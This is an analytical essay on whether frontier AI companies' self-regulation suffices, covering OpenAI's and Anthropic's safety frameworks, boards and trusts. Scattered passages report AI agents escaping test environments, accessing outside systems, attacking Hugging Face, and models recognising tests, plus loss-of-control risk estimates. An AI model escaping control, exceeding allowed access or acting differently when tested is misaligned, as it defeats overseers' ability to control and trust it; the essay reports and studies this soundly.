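# Whether AI Companies' Self-Regulation Is Enough, and How a Safety Identity Shapes Their Risk Decisions

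## What self-regulation and a safety identity mean at an AI company

Self-regulation is the practice by which a company or an industry writes, applies and enforces its own rules. In AI, it applies most notably to frontier developers, the handful of companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. For the most part, these companies decide for themselves what counts as too dangerous, how to test for it, and whether to release a model publicly. Many publish a safety framework, a document that names the capabilities the company treats as dangerous and describes what it will do when a model has them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. It found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary,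 though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into law.

Governments have had a reason to hold back on regulating AI, because early rules may lock in measures that don't work, although waiting for firm evidence may mean acting after the harm. Company staff see the models first and can change a company rule in weeks. But they work for the firm that profits from the release, which is why people question whether self-regulation is enough. Some of these firms also see themselves as safety organisations, and it is unclear whether that makes them more careful or just more confident.

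### How a company decides to release a model

A release decision is the choice of whether to make a model available and, if so, when, to whom and with what safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one process for making that decision.

The company first trains the model on enormous amounts of data, then trains it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. During or after training, staff test the model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). It is concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools they have, since a determined attacker would do the same. If automated tests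 leave doubt, they can add slower checks, such as laboratory studies or expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the model do harm. OpenAI treats even thorough test results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests could miss a dangerous capability.

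The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group compares them with the thresholds in the framework. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the safeguards they plan, and the group judges whether the remaining risk is small enough. The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make a decision without them. The board of directors, which has a safety committee, can reverse a decision.

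Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves the final decision in much the same place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decisions on the company's risk assessment and what it means for development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors. The exception is when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, in which case the board and the trust must both approve.

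The public learns of all this mainly through the system card, a report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes when it releases a model. Readers can therefore examine the company's reasoning only after it has made its decision. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, the first models released under the 2025 framework, OpenAI reported that the advisory group had reviewed the results and determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any of the three areas.

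Companies also use new models for their own coding and research, often before public release, and this internal deployment carries its own risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal use and external use. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed.

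### An if-then commitment, step by step

Most frameworks rest on promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop". For example, OpenAI's rule for biological and chemical weapons applies if a model gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have strong security around the model, and strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders.

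Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the testers have set the warning level on an automated biology test at 70 points, and a new model scores 74. The advisory group considers the score along with everything else it knows before deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold. It may ask for a laboratory study to see whether real novices do better with the model than without it. If they do, and the group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, staff have to show that their safeguards work. They might train the model to refuse, run monitors that catch dangerous conversations, and open the full capability only to biologists whose identity they have checked. If the group isn't satisfied, it can recommend more safeguards or a narrower release, which the chief executive then accepts or rejects.

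The decision here depends almost entirely on whether 74 points means real help to a real novice and whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI gives no number for the second. That may be unavoidable, since nobody knows how to calculate the odds of a bioterror attack precisely, but it means that a reader of the rule cannot predict what the company will do.

A competitor clause lets a company relax a safety promise depending on what its rivals do. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and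 it does not commit to taking the recommended measures alone.

OpenAI has a second threshold above "High", called "Critical". Its 2025 rule for models at that level was to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal test. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

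The tests led to a designation that called for stronger safeguards, and the company accepted a pause in training. That is more than a cynic would have predicted. But in those same weeks OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, as it had said in 2025 it expected to do before any model became Critical. Even with that notice, a company that can change the required safeguards while the condition that triggers them is being met has made a weaker promise than the wording suggests.

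### What the companies promised together

Two sets of joint voluntary commitments came before most of the frameworks now in force. These are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep.

In July 2023 several companies agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They would:

- have people inside and outside the company red-team major new models;
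- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

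The commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than any then on the market. None of the eight commitments specifies a test result that would stop a release. The White House presented them as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further on this point. Sixteen companies signed at first, and AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In it the company would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not stay below them. The signatories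 also promised to assign responsibility and resources for this work, to be open about how they carried it out, and to explain what part outsiders played, "if at all". Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and nobody has the job of checking. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and company schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 signatories and ranks the Seoul text among the two lightest.

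### Four things that are easy to confuse

Arguments about self-regulation often go wrong because one person is talking about a company's promises and another about its people. Suppose an engineer finds a worrying test result just before a launch. The company's culture affects whether she reports it and whether her manager welcomes the report. Its voluntary commitments determine whether anyone is obliged to act on the result. Its internal governance bodies determine who hears about it and whether that person can delay the launch. External rules, which someone other than the company sets and enforces, determine whether a regulator must be told and can forbid the launch over the company's objection.

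A company can be strong in one of these and weak in another. Internal bodies in particular vary a great deal in power. A board that can overrule the chief executive has more power than a committee whose members the chief executive appoints. Outsiders also can't easily check what happens inside these bodies. For example, in August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

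A government's involvement does not turn a promise into an external rule either. CSIS describes agreements under which five developers let a US federal centre test models before release, and a June 2026 executive order that set up only a voluntary scheme for such access. The government did impose an external rule that same month, when it used an export control directive to cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models.

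The line between self-regulation and law blurs where company frameworks have shaped legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A developer may therefore now have a legal duty to publish what it once published by choice. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, explains how its practices line up with the law, while its Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and only these additional practices are self-regulation (OpenAI, 2026).

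### Safety identity

A safety identity is the belief, shared by a company's staff and leaders, that safety defines the company and sets it apart from its rivals. Safety culture consists of habits, such as double-checking work, writing down near misses and speaking up to the boss. A hospital pharmacy can have excellent habits without anyone there thinking of it as the safe pharmacy, and a firm whose people all believe in its mission can still be sloppy. Safety marketing consists of claims to customers, politicians and recruits, which the people who write them may or may not believe.

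A company's beliefs about itself are hard to observe from outside, but they can show in how it argues. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the highest standard alone because, it says, if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, "responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research". This argument works only if Anthropic is one of the responsible developers and its presence near the frontier makes the world safer. Both may be true, but a company that had just grown used to thinking well of itself would say the same.

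One hypothesis is that a safety identity constrains risk-taking, because people who see themselves as careful find it hard to act carelessly, and their colleagues can shame them by quoting their own words. A rival hypothesis is that it makes people more willing to take risks, because those who are sure of their good motives judge their own risks less strictly (psychologists call this moral licensing) and come to treat continuing to compete as a safety measure.

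Both hypotheses could be right at different times in the same company. A safety argument for going ahead does not by itself prove the second, since the argument may be sound. Cases where safety and commercial advantage conflict are more informative.

### What "enough" could mean

The absence of a catastrophe is a poor test. A company with no rules at all might get lucky for years, and one with excellent rules might release a model that does harm nobody foresaw. It makes more sense to examine how a decision came about. Four questions fit any single decision, and a fifth fits the industry:

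1. Was there a rule before the decision?
2. Who judged whether the company had met it?
3. Did the rule hold when keeping it was costly?
4. Could anyone outside the company have compelled a different outcome?
5. Does the arrangement reach the least careful developer?

The order of events matters for self-regulation because a company that writes its rule after seeing the test results can fit the rule to the results. Revising a rule can be legitimate. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and a regulator would struggle to learn that fast. Judging a revision requires checking whether the company made it before or after knowing it would need it.

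Companies usually judge their own compliance. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its compliance and found small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It concluded that the risk had been minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. All of this may have been reasonable, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses. But the same organisation committed the lapses, assessed them and relaxed the rule. An independent audit by an outside body with access to non-public information would separate those roles. Anthropic's current policy requires a full external review of its risk reports only when a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information, or when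 the trust requests one.

Most releases provide no evidence on the third question. For example, OpenAI's advisory group found o3 below the High threshold, where the framework required no new safeguards, so OpenAI could easily comply. Useful evidence comes from the few cases where following a rule meant giving up money or a lead over rivals.

The key word in the fourth is "compelled". Outside testers can find a problem and journalists can publicise it, and either may change a chief executive's mind, but the chief executive still decides. A court or a regulator with legal power can take that choice away. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well the court or regulator understands the model, and legal power can also be used for purposes that have little to do with safety.

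A company's good conduct may not help with the fifth question. Anthropic has reasoned that if others paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If so, a company could answer the first four questions well while the overall danger stayed roughly at the level set by its least careful rival. This reasoning has limits, because a careful developer still prevents the harms its own models would have caused, and other developers may adopt its methods. But voluntary commitments bind only the companies that make them, and the developers that most need rules have the least reason to agree to them.

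## Who can overrule management: OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's trust

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic decide what their companies release, but neither is supposed to have final authority. OpenAI answers to the board of a nonprofit, and Anthropic has a trust that elects directors. Both arrangements assume that somebody with a duty to something other than profit should be able to overrule management. OpenAI's board acted on that idea in November 2023 by firing Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he returned five days later.

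### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and put the nonprofit's board in charge of it. The directors' legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. They owed no such duty to investors, whom OpenAI had warned to treat their money as something like a donation. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

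The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman as chair. In a public statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the decision only just before the public did.

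Over the weekend investors and senior staff pushed for Altman's return, and on Sunday he went to OpenAI's office to negotiate. The talks failed, and that night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group.

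On Monday most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that it had a job for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman the previous Friday.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides reached a deal. Altman would return under a new board of former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley, and Sutskever left the board. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

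### What the directors said later, and what the review found

The directors gave some of their fullest accounts in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Musk, a co-founder who now runs the competitor xAI, accused Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported Toner's testimony that a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty, had led to the firing, rather than any single act. Toner had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. This didn't surprise her, because she was used to the board knowing little, and she took it as a sign that Altman had no interest in helping the board oversee the company.

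McCauley was harsher in her deposition. According to Sarkari Forms, she described a "culture of lying" that had spread from Altman to other leaders, and accused him of dishonesty about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Musk's expert on nonprofit law said a board could not accept such conduct, assuming the lawyer could prove it.

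This testimony should be discounted somewhat, because Musk's side chose the expert and McCauley had lost her seat in the affair. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that when Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered that he had heard people say that. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal. Still, Toner and McCauley gave similar accounts, and Lopatto noted that Murati's testimony was similar to Toner's.

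The new board had already commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI kept the full report private, so outsiders can't check the lawyers' reasoning.

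The crisis seems to have had something to do with safety, whether or not the directors had a particular dangerous model in mind. A board whose job is to hold a company to its mission depends on the chief executive to tell it what the company is doing. If the directors had stopped believing him, they couldn't do that job.

### Why the board lost

The four directors had the legal authority to fire Altman, and they did. But they had no way to keep the company together afterwards.

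The employees could resign, and they had a financial reason to want Altman back. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and no buyer would pay that for a collapsing company. Microsoft supplied the data centres on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, and it had rights to much of OpenAI's existing technology. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, it would have had the people, the machines and a licence, leaving the board with little besides OpenAI's stated mission.

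On Monday night, a director who cared only about the mission had two options. She could hold out, in which case most of the staff would probably go on doing the same work at Microsoft with no nonprofit above them, or she could give in and save some kind of oversight. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that at the time she saw Altman's return as the best way to keep the company from disintegrating, according to Sarkari Forms. Giving in was therefore defensible on the board's own terms, which reflects rather badly on the governance structure.

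Some people blame the execution instead, because the directors gave staff no evidence, had no lasting replacement ready and surprised their most important partner. The board might have kept more of the staff if it had published its reasons on Friday, but it would still have been asking several hundred people to trust three outsiders and a chief scientist over a popular boss, and to give up a lot by doing so. Better preparation would have improved the board's odds, but the same people would still have been free to leave.

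### The powers OpenAI's foundation has now

Firing the chief executive is a blunt way to stop a dangerous release, and OpenAI has since created a more precise one. In May 2024 it announced a Safety and Security Committee of the board. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. The Decoder reported that after a 90-day review the committee became an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman stepped down from the committee.

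The larger change came in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in the change because they supervise charities. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, was to own around a quarter of the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). It controls the corporation through a special class of shares, which gives its board the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and the power to remove them.

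The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what the state got in return for not objecting. On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The safety committee belongs to the foundation. The committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board but may attend all board meetings. A contract must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security.

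The committee can also require safeguards or halt a release even if the model scores below every warning level in OpenAI's safety framework, the internal advisory group recommends release and Altman agrees. This power is stronger than any in the framework itself and, on paper, is one of the strongest internal checks in the industry.

The attorney general's powers are more limited. He gets quarterly meetings with senior people from the corporation, 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or a cut in its rights, and experts, paid for by the foundation, to review such deals. Disputes go to a San Francisco court. None of the 28 clauses lets him stop a release. He could presumably sue if management ignored a veto from the committee, but the committee would have to issue that veto first.

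The foundation also keeps its powers only as long as it holds its special shares, which its own board can decide to give up. Even so, the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the conversion, called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to the charity's purpose.

### Whether the committee has used them

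For some time, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether its safety committee had ever halted or changed a release. Kolter told reporters that the committee could request delays until certain safeguards were in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever intervened (Fortune, 2025).

In May 2026, he testified under oath that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions. He said management had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony in an audit of the deal, calls this encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know which models were involved or why.

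The testimony is good evidence that the committee's power is real. It also fits the lesson of 2023, because delaying a launch by a few weeks doesn't make people resign or put the company at risk. Management's lack of pushback may mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for things management could easily give. Kolter spoke of requesting delays, whereas the memorandum lets the committee require them, and there is no public case in which Altman wanted to release a model and the committee refused.

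The committee may also know too little to oversee the company well. It consists of part-time directors, and the campaigners found no public sign that the foundation had hired anyone to help them. The foundation has plenty of money to do so, as Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) indicates. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the campaigners could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes from test environments. A veto over releases also does little to stop a model from causing harm before anyone proposes to release it.

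Two months later Paul Christiano joined the committee. He is an alignment researcher who left OpenAI in 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, which makes him hard to dismiss as a company loyalist. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His rough personal estimate of that risk was 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He also asked the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

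Christiano and Kolter sit only on the foundation's board. The other nine of its 11 directors also sit on the corporation's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year. The review cites evidence from the Musk trial that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold personal stakes in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Most of the people charged with putting the mission first are therefore also responsible for the business, and some have money in one of its suppliers. This doesn't prove that any director has voted the wrong way.

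In November 2026 California, which had negotiated these safeguards, sued both OpenAI's foundation and its corporation. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of misleading the public about safety and testing dangerous models without proper controls. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. A court has yet to weigh these allegations. The memorandum had promised the attorney general timely information about OpenAI's operations, but a year later he was complaining that he couldn't get it even with subpoenas. He sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which allow for an injunction. The complaint also quotes a warning about loss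 of control in words that match Christiano's statement, so the state is using a foundation director's own assessment against the foundation.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Its stated purpose, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic argued that being a public benefit corporation wasn't enough, because that legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answer to the public. So the company created a separate body, designed for five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and gave it a special class of shares with the right to elect some of the directors.

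Anthropic chose the first trustees. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. On Anthropic's seven-seat board before its stock market listing, the trust elected four directors, ordinary shareholders elected two (Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president), and investors with preferred shares elected one.

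The trust's directors held four of the board's seven seats until one resigned in May 2026. The seat was still empty in early October, so for about five months the trust had no majority, with three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere. The chief executive broke any tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have restored the majority by appointing someone, and directors don't necessarily vote in blocs. Still, it is odd that the trustees left the seat empty in a year when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

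The trust also works more slowly than OpenAI's committee. If the trustees decided that a coming release was too dangerous, they could advise the board and the company's leaders against it. If that failed, they could replace the directors they appoint, and the new majority could overrule the chief executive, but by then the model might have been public for weeks. Anthropic needs the trust's approval beforehand only when it uses its competitors' risks to justify going ahead. It must also notify the trust before certain acts, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

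Even a board majority might not give the trust the final say. When Anthropic announced the trust, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and defended this as a failsafe for an experimental structure. The defense is fair, since trustees who choose their own successors could go wrong with nobody to correct them. But loops found no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement was also private. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in a Swiss business magazine, also called the trust opaque but said it can stop company decisions.

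### What the stock listing changed

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed in October as required to go public, confirms that the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. It also describes the creation of a single share for a company owned by the seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Employees get a class of shares with votes on only a few subjects. Another class, held mainly by business partners, ordinarily has no votes.

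Outside investors therefore can't elect any director against the founders' wishes. This is Anthropic's best answer to the fear that going public would give Wall Street control of the company. Anthropic adds that the trustees are meant to be independent and financially disinterested.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. They can apparently do this with a vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to overturn their board. The founders may be the people who care most about safety, and their control may protect the company from investors who care less, but that protection depends on the character of seven people. The trust becomes the main check only after enough of them have left. Mowshowitz doubts that it would be much of a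 safety check even then, calling it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its three directors in October were Reed Hastings of Netflix, the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. They know how to run large companies, but none of them is known for work on AI safety.

Anthropic's directors also have a looser legal duty than OpenAI's. The filing requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit purpose. OpenAI's directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests when making decisions about safety. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described Anthropic's duty as leaving "wiggle room".

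Far more money is now involved. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the November share sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Google bought about $10 billion of its stock and Broadcom about $1 billion, and both have other financial ties to the company. Broadcom supplies it with computing equipment and offers to finance some of the payments. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Most of these suppliers can influence Anthropic without a vote, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. If the trust's directors ordered a long pause, Anthropic would still have to pay for computing, its share price would fall the same day and its employees' savings would shrink.

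### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind has no equivalent of the foundation or the trust. It belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Under its safety framework, plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities go to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Employees sit on these councils and may be better informed than OpenAI's part-time directors. But the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found it unclear which of the company's internal bodies can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. A council member who is worried about a launch may therefore have no option except to persuade the executives who want it. The institute recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer, settle who has the authority to decide and submit to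 an independent audit.

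## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

A board or trust restrains a company only if its members are willing to act, but a promise can work without them, as long as the company keeps it. The best-known such promise in AI was Anthropic's. From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic said it would stop building more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise before it ever had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

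### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic put off defining the higher levels, but promised to write the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

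Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its "ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the model's level. It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable, whether through more computing power or better algorithms.

The commitment covered training as well as release. If tests halfway through a training run had shown that the model was about to reach ASL-3, and Anthropic's security was still too weak to keep a criminal gang from stealing it, Anthropic would have had to stop the run until the security was ready, while its rivals went on training. A long pause in training could make a company lose its place at the frontier, which is more serious than losing some sales because of a late release.

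Anthropic also wrote that a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable, a rule meant to avoid a race to the bottom. There was a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", in which, according to GovAI, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Anthropic said from the start that it could also amend the policy through a formal process.

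But Anthropic presented the promise as firm. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its submission on the British government's proposals for AI safety, said the company was adopting the RSP "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The policy described the ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two.

### How the policy loosened before 2026

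Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the promise. Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a danger threshold unless the company could show that the model was safely below it.

Most of the other changes gave the company more discretion. A model that could copy itself would now trigger more testing instead of ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic no longer fixed its tests in advance, because it found that the best tests changed too often. If it could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would reduce the risk in other ways until it could. It also widened the competitor clause. GovAI reports that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds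 without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic would press the US government to regulate.

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, on the grounds that capabilities don't advance in neat steps. In May, the same month it switched on its ASL-3 protections, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees who could steal a model added little to it. The argument is reasonable, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, since it justified dropping the hardest part of the standard just as the standard came into force.

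### What version 3.0 took out

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped its promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also stopped specifying safeguards for increasingly high safety levels, and it moved its most demanding security standard into a list of recommendations for the industry. That standard, Security Level 4 on a scale from the think tank RAND, is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model.

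Anthropic still promises to maintain at least its existing ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if competitors were careless, but now it starts from a lower standard and raises it if competitors are careful or far behind.

The difference is clearest for a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a model make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The company should also show that a malicious insider couldn't do so, and that the model itself has no dangerous goals. Anthropic itself promises to complete some ambitious security projects, keep central records of its AI development, test the model's behaviour, and publish what it finds. It expects to lead the industry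 but doesn't guarantee that the result will be safe.

The timing of the new policy is somewhat suspicious. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain how it had contained the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold. In Anthropic's defence, it had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models without waiting for one to cross the threshold, and work on the new policy had started a year earlier.

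### What replaced it

The new policy relies mainly on public disclosure. Anthropic must keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. The goals are not "hard commitments", but Anthropic grades itself on them in public and promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. By April 2 it had met two of the goals. One was to launch its "moonshot" security projects. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves, which was sensible because launching a project is much easier than making it work.

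Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which describes one model, the report covers all of the company's public models and its riskiest internal ones. The company must estimate the overall danger and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic thinks the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and it defends its own conduct partly by pointing to other companies, it must compare itself with those companies and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

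External review is the most promising addition. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their assessment within 30 days of receiving it. They can criticise the company freely as long as they keep its secrets. But Anthropic has to commission a full review only in the narrow circumstances described earlier. It sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board, so their assessment may well come after the decision. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the reviewers, which makes the arrangement somewhat more independent.

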